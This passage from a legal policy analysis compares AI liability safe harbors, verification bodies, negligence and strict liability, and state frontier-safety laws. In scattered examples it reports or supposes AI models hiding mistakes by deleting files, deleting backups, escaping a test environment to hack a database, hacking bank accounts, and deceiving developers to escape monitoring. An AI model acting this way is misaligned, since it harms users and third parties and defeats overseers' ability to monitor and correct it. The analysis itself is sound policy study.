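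The enacted law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbor. It gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for IVOs. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make anyone liable. In a suit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under those standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

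Legislators added the second provision in July 2026, and it puts California at the weakest level of protection, where compliance is only evidence of care. The provision may still help a careful developer a little, because it makes it harder for a judge to keep a proper audit from the jury, as Pennsylvania courts keep out safety standards in products liability cases. It could also hurt a careless developer, because once the developer tells the jury about its audit, the victim's lawyer will want to know what the auditors found and whether the company fixed it.

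Developers may still have reasons to seek an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested in 2025 that trust could be a sufficient incentive, because businesses, consumers and government buyers might prefer certified products. California will now test that idea, but the test will produce little evidence until the state has designated some IVOs.

### Narrower protection in Ohio

Ohio's HB 628 keeps the liability protection that California dropped, but limits it more carefully. An organization applying for an IVO license must list the risks it wants to verify and define an acceptable level for each, with measurable targets and data sources. The attorney general licenses it only for the risks its plan handles adequately. A developer or a company using the model gets a presumption against liability if a licensed IVO had verified the model at the time of the injury and the injury arose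 from a risk the IVO had checked.

Suppose an IVO has verified a model only for its potential to help people make biological weapons, and the model then damages a hospital's computers. The presumption doesn't apply, because nobody checked the model for the risk that led to the damage. Under California's first version, the certificate would have defeated the hospital's claim regardless of what the certifier had examined. That version also let an organization whose plan covered one part of the AI market certify products in another.

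Within its limits, Ohio's presumption is much stronger than California's was. To overcome it, the victim must establish two separate grounds, one of which concerns specified conduct by the defendant, and must do so with "clear and convincing" evidence. If the jury thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the defendant did what the victim alleges, the victim has met the usual "more likely than not" test but probably not Ohio's.

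Ohio also addresses the fear of a race to the bottom. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified causes material harm of the type the IVO was supposed to prevent, but may first give the IVO a chance to correct the problem. Because one bad model could end its business, an IVO has a strong reason to be strict, but it also has a reason to turn away the most capable models, which may most need checking. If much of the industry came to depend on a single IVO, an attorney general might be reluctant to revoke its license.

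The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills, expects HB 628 to affect very few civil cases in the near term. If so, the bill would save little court time, and the case for it would depend almost entirely on whether verification makes AI systems safer. Fathom testified in favor of the bill at one of the committee hearings in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

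Other legislatures have taken up IVOs without clearly adopting the liability protection. Virginia's SB 384 provides only for a study. Connecticut's General Assembly passed HB 5222, which would create a voluntary pilot program for IVOs, according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, a May 2026 issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would have a federal center license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. The center could refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. If verification is compulsory, legislators no longer need to offer a liability shield to get developers to volunteer for it. The two representatives introduced their FRONTIER Act in July. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that the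 act would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic danger.

### Publication as the price of protection: Illinois SB 3444

Certification is expensive, and it requires a body that developers, victims and the state all trust. A legislature can avoid both problems by protecting developers that publish their safety practices. Illinois considered a bill of this kind, SB 3444, in 2026.

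The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on the model's test results at release. The protocol would have to summarize how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would worry it, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it guards the model against theft.

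A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to cause or enable the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill therefore left most injuries, including suicides after conversations with a chatbot, to ordinary law.

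Oddly, the thresholds protect a developer only when the harm is large enough. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon. If the attack kills or seriously injures 99 people and does little property damage, the families can sue for negligence. With one more victim, the developer is protected. A cap on damages would keep a disaster from destroying a useful company, which is the usual reason given for limiting liability, and would still leave victims of the largest disasters with some compensation. Even without a cap, not every critical harm would bankrupt a leading developer. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion, and a company of that size could survive a judgment of $1 billion.

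The conditions were also easy to meet. The bill listed the subjects that protocols had to cover but set no standard for the quality of tests or safeguards, so a developer could have met the first condition by publishing a weak protocol and following it. The developer would have had no duty to keep following the protocol after release. It could also have skipped both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated. No agency would have reviewed the documents.

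Another clause treated a developer as compliant if it followed a "substantially similar" safety law in another state. SB 53, a 2025 California law, already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If that law counted as substantially similar, these developers would have received the Illinois protection for work they already had to do, and Illinois would have gained no additional safety.

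OpenAI supported the bill, saying that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the protection, since developers could still be liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. But the protection was very broad for the disasters it covered, because a victim who proved that the developer had been careless would still lose.

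Two law professors were just as critical. Anat Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not commonly depend on intent or recklessness, because fault typically does not matter in such cases. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers nearly complete protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

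OpenAI changed its position within weeks. In written testimony to the Illinois Senate in May 2026, which Transformer obtained, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for support. That explanation is somewhat hard to reconcile with the record, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI".

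By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits. SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the bill's official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, uses publication more cautiously. It would protect a developer when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and of the instructions that govern its behavior, and document the model's known limitations for the professionals who use it. The developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud.

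This protection is easier to defend than the Illinois shield because the published information goes to someone who can act on it. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads a certain type of scan can check those scans. The doctor also remains liable for malpractice, so a patient may still have someone to sue. But if a careful doctor could not have spotted the error, the patient may recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer.

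### Defenses tied to a federal framework

Texas and Colorado pointed to existing guidance, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, instead of relying on private certifiers or writing new lists of practices. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system, and it leaves most of the technical choices to the organization using it.

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as inciting self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A company has a defense if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through testing, or through an internal review if it also substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI or a similar framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense protects companies from state penalties but not from ordinary negligence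 suits by injured people.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It gave companies an affirmative defense if they found and corrected a violation and were following NIST's framework or an equivalent. Like the Texas defense, this defense applied only to enforcement by the state attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the act in May 2026, before the original was due to take effect.

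Both defenses reward companies for finding their own mistakes, unlike the first version of SB 813, which rewarded users of certified models for not looking for problems. But the defenses are less useful as a template for frontier AI liability, because a framework general enough to cover a bank's loan software and a hospital's scheduling system gives little guidance on whether a developer tested a frontier model well enough. A court would still have to decide that.

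The table compares Ball's proposal with the bills and laws that give legal weight to safety practices.

| Measure | What the company must do | Who checks | Legal effect | Harms covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Join a private scheme and earn its certificate | Private body authorized by the government | Protection from tort liability | Harm from customers' misuse | Proposal, 2025 |
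| California SB 813, March 2025 | Have the model certified | Private body designated by the attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct | Personal injury and property damage | Superseded |
| California SB 813, May 2025 | Have the model certified | The same | Weak presumption of reasonable care, for developers only | Personal injury and property damage | Superseded |
| California SB 813, final | Nothing; audits are voluntary | IVO or other auditor | An audit is relevant evidence | Any harm from an AI system | Signed September 9, 2026 |
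| Ohio HB 628 | Have the model verified and keep it verified | IVO licensed by the attorney general | Strong presumption against liability | Injury or damage from a verified risk | House committee hearings in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish a safety protocol and test report; follow the protocol until release | No agency | Immunity, except for intent or recklessness | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in two types of disaster | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
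| Federal RISE Act | Publish details of the model and its limitations | No agency | Immunity, except for recklessness or fraud | Errors in a licensed professional's work for a client | Introduced June 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Discover its own violation, for example through a review that follows NIST guidance | Attorney general | Defense to state penalties | Uses of AI that the act bans | In force |
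| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Find and correct its own violation; follow NIST's framework | Attorney general | Affirmative defense to state enforcement | Discrimination by AI systems | Replacement signed in May 2026 |

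## The case for ordinary liability without a safe harbor

Opponents of AI safe harbors can point out that negligence law already gives developers credit for following safety practices. A developer can usually tell the jury about every test it ran, and the jury decides how much that evidence is worth. But the developer can't end the case just by showing that it followed every practice on a list. Opponents want to keep that rule, and some would make developers easier to sue.

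### Why compliance is only evidence

The leading decision on industry custom is another of Judge Hand's shipping cases, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Hardly any tug company supplied receivers, so the owner could argue that it had followed industry practice. Hand still held that the tugs were badly equipped. A receiver was cheap, and a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

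This principle matters in an industry with only a few leading companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that one AI company's careless practices could spread because its competitors would feel pressure to adopt them. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, skipping a safety test would not count as reasonable care merely because every company skipped it.

The same is true of safety statutes under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*. Violating one usually counts as negligence in itself, but a defendant who complied can still be found negligent. The main exception is when the statute forbids the extra precaution that the defendant is accused of failing to take.

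This asymmetry exists because most safety rules are minimums. Drafters who write one rule for many situations tend to require only as much care as the least dangerous of them calls for, which is nearly always less than what is reasonable in a particular case. Someone who breaks the rule has therefore nearly always taken less than reasonable care, but even exceeding its requirements doesn't guarantee that a person has taken enough.

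Suppose a law requires two days of hacking tests for every new model. A developer that tests for one day is almost certainly careless. Two days may be plenty for a model that writes advertisements but far too little for one that can break into bank networks.

Supporters of safe harbors can reply that a legislature doesn't have to write a minimum. If it sets m above r in nearly every case, compliance does show that the developer was careful. California's first version of SB 813 tried to do this by requiring "heightened care", whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have accepted a weak protocol. The reply is sound, but a list demanding enough to be a good safe harbor is too demanding to be a good minimum, because many careful developers would fall short of it. So legislators can't just attach a liability shield to an existing set of minimum requirements.

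### What developers know and legislators don't

A developer can find dangers in its own model that legislators don't know about. Liability gives it a reason to act on those dangers, including by taking precautions that are not on any list of named safety practices.

Suppose a developer discovers that its model sometimes deletes files to hide its mistakes. A $1 million monitoring system would reduce the expected harm from $8 million to $5 million. The system is worth buying, but no statute mentions it.

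- If a safe harbor gives the developer a complete defense, it pays nothing for the harm either way. Monitoring only adds $1 million to its costs, so it has no financial reason to buy the system.
- Under strict liability, its expected cost is $8 million without monitoring and $6 million with it, so it buys the system.
- Under negligence, the result depends on whether victims can prove that the developer should have monitored the model. If monitoring would protect it completely from liability, it buys the system when victims have more than a one in eight chance of winning without it.

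The last case shows why Weil prefers strict liability. Under negligence, victims have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and the developer may be the only one that knows about it. And if nobody knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still expose other people to a large risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the resulting harm anyway, which gives it a reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to release the model at all.

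Even strict liability can't make a developer pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. An invented example shows how this might work. A flaw has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $20 million accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The disaster adds 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion to the expected harm. To make the developer take this into account, a court would have to add punitive damages D to the judgment for the smaller accident, where

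0.1 × D = $1 billion.

D is therefore $10 billion. The developer would now have a strong reason to fix the flaw before anything went wrong, if it could pay such an award. The method also assumes that the same repair prevents both events. A developer that found a cheap way to prevent only the small accidents would avoid the punitive damages and leave the larger danger in place.

Courts might not allow such an award, which is 500 times the compensatory damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Supporters of safe harbors can add that a jury would have to estimate the chance and cost of a disaster that had never happened. If experts don't know enough to list adequate safety practices, they may not know enough to make this estimate either. Weil's side can partly answer that even an estimate half as high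 as it should be gives the developer some reason to fix the flaw, while a safe harbor list that omits the flaw gives it none.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for a different reason. Many benefits of an AI model go to people who never pay its developer, such as the customers of a bank that uses it to find security flaws. Suppose a model produces public benefits worth 100, earns its developer 20 and causes harm of 30 through criminal misuse. Releasing it is good for society, but a developer that must pay for all the harm would lose 10 and might withhold it. A court applying negligence law can consider the wider benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

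Relying on what developers know also has a drawback. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing new risks, since an alarming test result can later help a victim in court. This is probably the best reply from supporters of safe harbors, who could make thorough testing and disclosure a condition of protection. It works only if the conditions require developers to look for problems. The first version of SB 813 discouraged users of certified models from doing so.

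Lobbying is another reason to be wary of an official list. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that companies will find it harder to influence many courts in different states than one regulator. This advantage is limited because companies can also lobby legislatures to change tort law, as supporters of SB 3444 tried to do.

Some people see merit in both approaches. Ball proposed protecting certified developers and also wrote a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, meant to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance". The statute would also create a three-year national learning period to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations.

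### Adapting negligence to AI

Ordinary negligence law has gaps of its own. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversations that cause severe distress. Under existing law the victim may have no claim in either case, because people owe a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A human who did these things could be liable for an intentional tort, but nobody can sue an AI model, because it is not a legal person.

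Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill this gap by widening the developer's duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person took them. The defrauded customer would still have to prove the developer was careless, but the judge could no longer dismiss the claim just because the loss was financial.

Proving carelessness is expensive because the developer holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a chatbot encouraged a teenager to commit suicide, for example, the family would have to show that it did so and that this caused the death. The jury could then infer that the developer had been careless, even without expert testimony about how it trained the model. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken proper care, and under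 a more aggressive version of the doctrine it would lose unless it succeeded.

Courts already allow similar inferences. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby, the accident itself suggests that someone was careless. Ramakrishnan expects many families could find enough evidence to reach a jury under current law. The doctrine would mainly spare them expense and uncertainty, so they could sue more easily and settle for more.

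Courts would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. They could ask whether a person who behaved like the model would have committed a crime or an intentional tort, whether the model violated clear public expectations of safety, or whether it did something its developer specifically meant to prevent. The third test is the easiest to apply when a developer has published detailed rules for its model, but it could encourage developers to publish vaguer rules.

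Ramakrishnan prefers this approach to relying on products liability, which mainly covers things that companies sell or distribute. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. OpenAI had not sold the model in that form, so products liability might not apply, but the duty to take reasonable care does. The same is true when a company fails to protect a model from thieves.

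Supporters of safe harbors can reply that these reforms are proposals, and that courts may take many years to adopt them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then. A legislature could enact the wider duty right away and add a safe harbor to it. That would be a reasonable bargain if the listed practices were good, since victims would gain claims they do not have now. Ramakrishnan's reforms are therefore compatible with some safe harbors. They conflict most directly with a complete defense, under which the model's behavior would no longer matter once the developer had proved compliance.

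Ramakrishnan also does not think courts alone are enough, and calls liability after the event "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", mainly because it discourages developers from investigating risks.

### Who pays when the list is incomplete

Suppose a statute lists tests for hacking and biological weapons, and a developer's model passes all of them. The developer's engineers then notice that the model sometimes deletes backups, which the statute does not mention. The developer releases the model anyway, and a hospital loses its patient records. Under ordinary negligence law, the hospital has a good claim. If passing those tests is a complete defense, the hospital bears the loss, even though it did not help write the list and could not have learned about the flaw.

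Supporters can answer that the safe harbor should protect developers only from liability for the risks its list covers, as under Ohio's HB 628, so that the hospital could sue. This limit would not help the hospital if the list covered the deletion of backups but named an inadequate test for it. The developer would then be protected even if its engineers knew the test was inadequate, unless the statute made an exception for what they knew.

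Supporters can also point out that negligence law doesn't guarantee compensation. If the developer had taken reasonable care and missed the flaw, the hospital would bear the loss with or without a safe harbor. Victims may not even realize they have a claim. The federal NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* observes that proof, "or even recognition", that an AI system caused harm can be hard to obtain. So the argument that innocent victims should never bear the loss supports strict liability or a compensation scheme more than it supports ordinary negligence. Jin Yoshikawa, whom Ramakrishnan cites, has proposed social insurance that would pay for AI injuries regardless of fault. A legislature could combine such a scheme with a safe harbor, but it would then need another way to make developers pay for the risks they create.

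A safe harbor can protect a careless developer when the legislature has left a needed precaution off its list. There is little reason for the victim to bear the resulting loss, since the developer is usually better able to prevent the harm, and it profits from the model.

### Bills that would widen liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration was also arguing for liability rather than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents address how careful developers must be or who pays when an agent causes harm (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

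Another hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues helps show what the bills would change. A user tells an AI agent to make money, and the agent hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. An account holder who sues the developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed a duty to prevent a financial loss and was careless, and that the hacking was foreseeable. Weil told reporters that an agent might do something a person could go to prison for, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

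California's AB 316, a 2025 law separate from the bills on audits, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in such a case by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The account holder still has to prove every element of the claim, and the developer can still argue that the hacking was unforeseeable.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. This would settle whether software is a product or a service, which is still an open question in state courts. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could sue over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects.

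Under the bill's text, reproduced on congress.wiki, a person who challenges an AI system's design must prove that the developer failed to exercise reasonable care, even though AI is classed as a product. One route to liability is to show that a reasonable alternative design was available, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a company that only deployed the system could seek dismissal if the developer was available to be sued and able to pay.

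Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability at a September 30, 2026, subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. Around the same time, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally requires proof of intent and bars civil suits for negligent software design.

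According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the new bill would make a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The account holder would no longer have to find a human who intended the break-in. But "reasonable safeguards" is a standard, so a court would still have to decide whether the developer had done enough. The bill's criminal penalties could also increase developers' demand for a safe harbor.

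Representative Lori Trahan went further a week later. Stanciuc reports that her draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make developers responsible for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the act would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the account holder is a third party. A safe harbor that only deemed the developer to have taken reasonable care would not protect it from such a claim.

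The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state law that would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would treat frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity when a model causes catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done nearly the reverse, reducing developers' liability only for very large disasters. The model law would not help the account holder, because a single robbery does not count as a catastrophe.

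| Measure | What it changes for the account holder | Is the developer's care still at issue? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | The developer can't argue that the agent acted autonomously | Yes | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | The agent counts as a product, and there is a federal claim | Yes, for design defects | Introduced September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody has to have intended the hacking | Yes, the safeguards must be reasonable | Proposed autumn 2026 |
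| CLAIM Act | The developer is liable even if it was careful | No | Draft released October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model law | Nothing, unless the harm is catastrophic | No, for catastrophic harm | Model bill, July 2026 |

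## The case for mandatory practices without liability protection

Wider liability does little about a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, or about harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. Some people therefore want the law to require safety practices, enforced by a public official, and to leave victims' claims as they are. A developer could then face a penalty for skipping a required practice even if its model hurt nobody, and it could still lose a negligence suit after carrying out all of them.

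### When regulation works better than liability

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two by looking at four things:

- Knowledge: companies usually know more than a regulator about their own risks and what precautions cost. This favors liability, which lets them choose the precautions.
- Running costs: a regulator has to check every company, whereas courts act only after someone suffers harm. This also favors liability.
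- Ability to pay: liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm larger than its assets. This favors regulation.
- Escape from suit: companies often pay nothing when each victim loses only a little, when the harm takes years to appear, or when nobody can tell who caused it. This favors regulation too.

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a $100 million security program would halve that chance. The program would prevent an expected loss of 0.0005 × $500 billion = $250 million, which is more than it costs. But the developer can lose no more than $10 billion, so the program would save it at most 0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million. Even strict liability for the disaster would therefore give the developer no financial reason to spend $100 million. A legal requirement applies before the disaster, while the developer can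 still afford the program.

Developers may escape suit over scams that their models help carry out. If criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails and victims can trace one loss in twenty to its developer, the developer expects to pay for at most 5% of the harm. By contrast, a family suing over a teenager's conversations with a chatbot can identify the company, which can probably pay. Shavell's comparison therefore supports regulation much more strongly for catastrophes and widespread misuse than for the injuries behind most of the lawsuits so far.

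The main difficulty is still that developers know more than regulators. A regulator has to get information from the companies before it can set useful requirements.

### A minimum with liability on top

Lawmakers can require safety practices and also keep developers liable for harm. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) built on Calfee and Craswell's work on uncertainty about negligence law. When that uncertainty leads companies to take too little care, a mandatory minimum can correct the shortfall, and the threat of liability gives them a reason to do more than the minimum. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that lawmakers who use both should generally set the minimum lower than they would if they relied on regulation alone.

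If lawmakers set the minimum low because they expect liability to encourage further care, a safe harbor that makes compliance a complete defense removes that incentive and leaves only the low minimum. Shavell also thought compliance should not automatically excuse a company from liability, because a company with unusually dangerous activities would then have no reason to do more than the rule required.

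In the earlier numerical example, a developer could run tests costing 3 and add a further measure costing 1. A good list names the tests, while a bad list names the weak practice, which costs 1 and reduces the expected harm only from 10 to 9. The developer already takes too much care under strict courts and none under lenient ones. The table compares the two policies by total social cost, assuming that developers obey the requirement and ignoring the cost of enforcing it.

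| Policy | Strict courts | Lenient courts |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | 7.5 | 10 |
| Safe harbor, good list | 7 | 7 |
| Safe harbor, bad list | 10 | 10 |
| Requirement with liability kept, good list | 7.5 | 7 |
| Requirement with liability kept, bad list | 8.5 | 10 |

If courts are strict, a bad list does less damage as a requirement than as a safe harbor. The developer carries out the weak practice but also runs the tests and takes the further measure, because otherwise it would probably lose in court. The total is 1 + 4 + 3.5 = 8.5, assuming the weak practice prevents no additional harm once the developer has run the tests. If courts are lenient, liability gives the developer no reason to do more, so it stops at the weak practice.

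When courts are lenient, a good list works equally well as a requirement or a safe harbor, except that under the requirement victims keep their claims and recover 0.20 × 4 = 0.8 on average. When courts are strict, the safe harbor does slightly better because it stops the developer from buying the wasteful further measure.

### The objection to double exposure

Developers can object that they would have to pay for compliance and then pay damages when a jury decides that compliance was not enough, so some might withhold useful products. Suppose the developer in the example faces strict courts and would earn 4 from releasing its model, while the public would gain another 6. Its precautions and expected damages would total 4.175, so it does not release the model. With a safe harbor for the tests, its cost would be 3, so it releases the model and society gains 10 − 7 = 3.

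The example supports the objection, but it also shows that uncertain negligence law deters the developer, rather than the requirement. Fear of liability would already make the developer run the tests and take the further measure, so requiring the tests adds nothing to its costs. A requirement does add to the burden when it names a practice the developer would not otherwise have chosen, or when the paperwork is expensive. It can also increase the risk of losing a lawsuit, because the documents a developer must publish may help a victim show what the developer knew.

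Some evidence suggests that the burden is tolerable for the largest companies. California's legislature found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315 even though it gives them no protection from injury suits. They may have preferred a moderate law to a stricter one later, so their support doesn't prove that the burden is light. It is even weaker evidence about smaller developers, but the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

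### What California, New York and Illinois enacted

The three states with broad safety laws for frontier developers all made safety practices mandatory without changing the rules for injury claims. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to closely resemble California's law. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first of the three to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

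SB 315 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, places four main duties on a large developer of such models:

1. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The framework explains, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, and how it protects the model from theft.
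2. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.
3. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
4. It must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

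A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or a model that evades human control. Most chatbot injuries fall outside this definition, so the ordinary claims that SB 315 preserves are the main legal response to them.

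An incident can be reportable even if it hurts no one. For example, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is reportable if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. These reports could give officials some of the experience that Swire wanted regulators to have before they wrote safe harbors. Illinois exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, so the public will learn about them mostly through annual summaries.

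The table draws on the Illinois text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the California statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Published framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
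| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Private suits under the act | Employees, over retaliation for whistleblowing | None | None |
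| Existing injury claims | Kept | Kept | Kept |

All three laws state that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A hospital that lost its records to a malfunctioning model could not sue a developer in New York or Illinois merely for reporting the incident late, but it could still sue for negligence and try to use the published framework as evidence. None of the laws makes compliance a defense to that claim, so compliance remains only evidence of care. New York's law also expressly preserves a developer's ordinary causation argument that someone or something else was responsible for the harm.

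Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) uses the term "safe harbor" for a clause in these laws that lets a developer satisfy state law by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. In Illinois the clause can cover the whole act, but the federal standard must also require outside audits. In California and New York it covers only incident reports. The clause protects a developer from state penalties but does not affect an injured person's claim. A developer that opts for the federal standard and then fails to meet it has violated the state law.

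The weakness of this template is that developers write most of the requirements themselves. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover but do not set an acceptable level of risk. Illinois's auditors report on whether the company met its duties under the act, not on whether the model is safe enough to release. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

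Penalties are also small. If a developer promised the $100 million security program in its framework and never built it, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million. Bad publicity and the prospect of negligence suits may matter more, so the decision to preserve those suits is important. A legislature that let developers write their own minimum requirements and treated compliance as a complete defense would let them set the conditions for their own immunity. Illinois's SB 3444 proposed something close to this.

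Another Illinois bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have gone further on substance. Munis reported in April 2026 that Anthropic supported the bill. As introduced, it would require a large developer to write a plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk." It would also forbid the developer from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. A developer could not comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, but someone would have to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as a jury does in a negligence case.

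SB 3261 would also require providers of large chatbots to plan for the risk that a chatbot drives a minor to self-harm or severe emotional distress, and to report any resulting death or injury. The bill had no recorded vote by mid-May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026).

### The unsettled federal position

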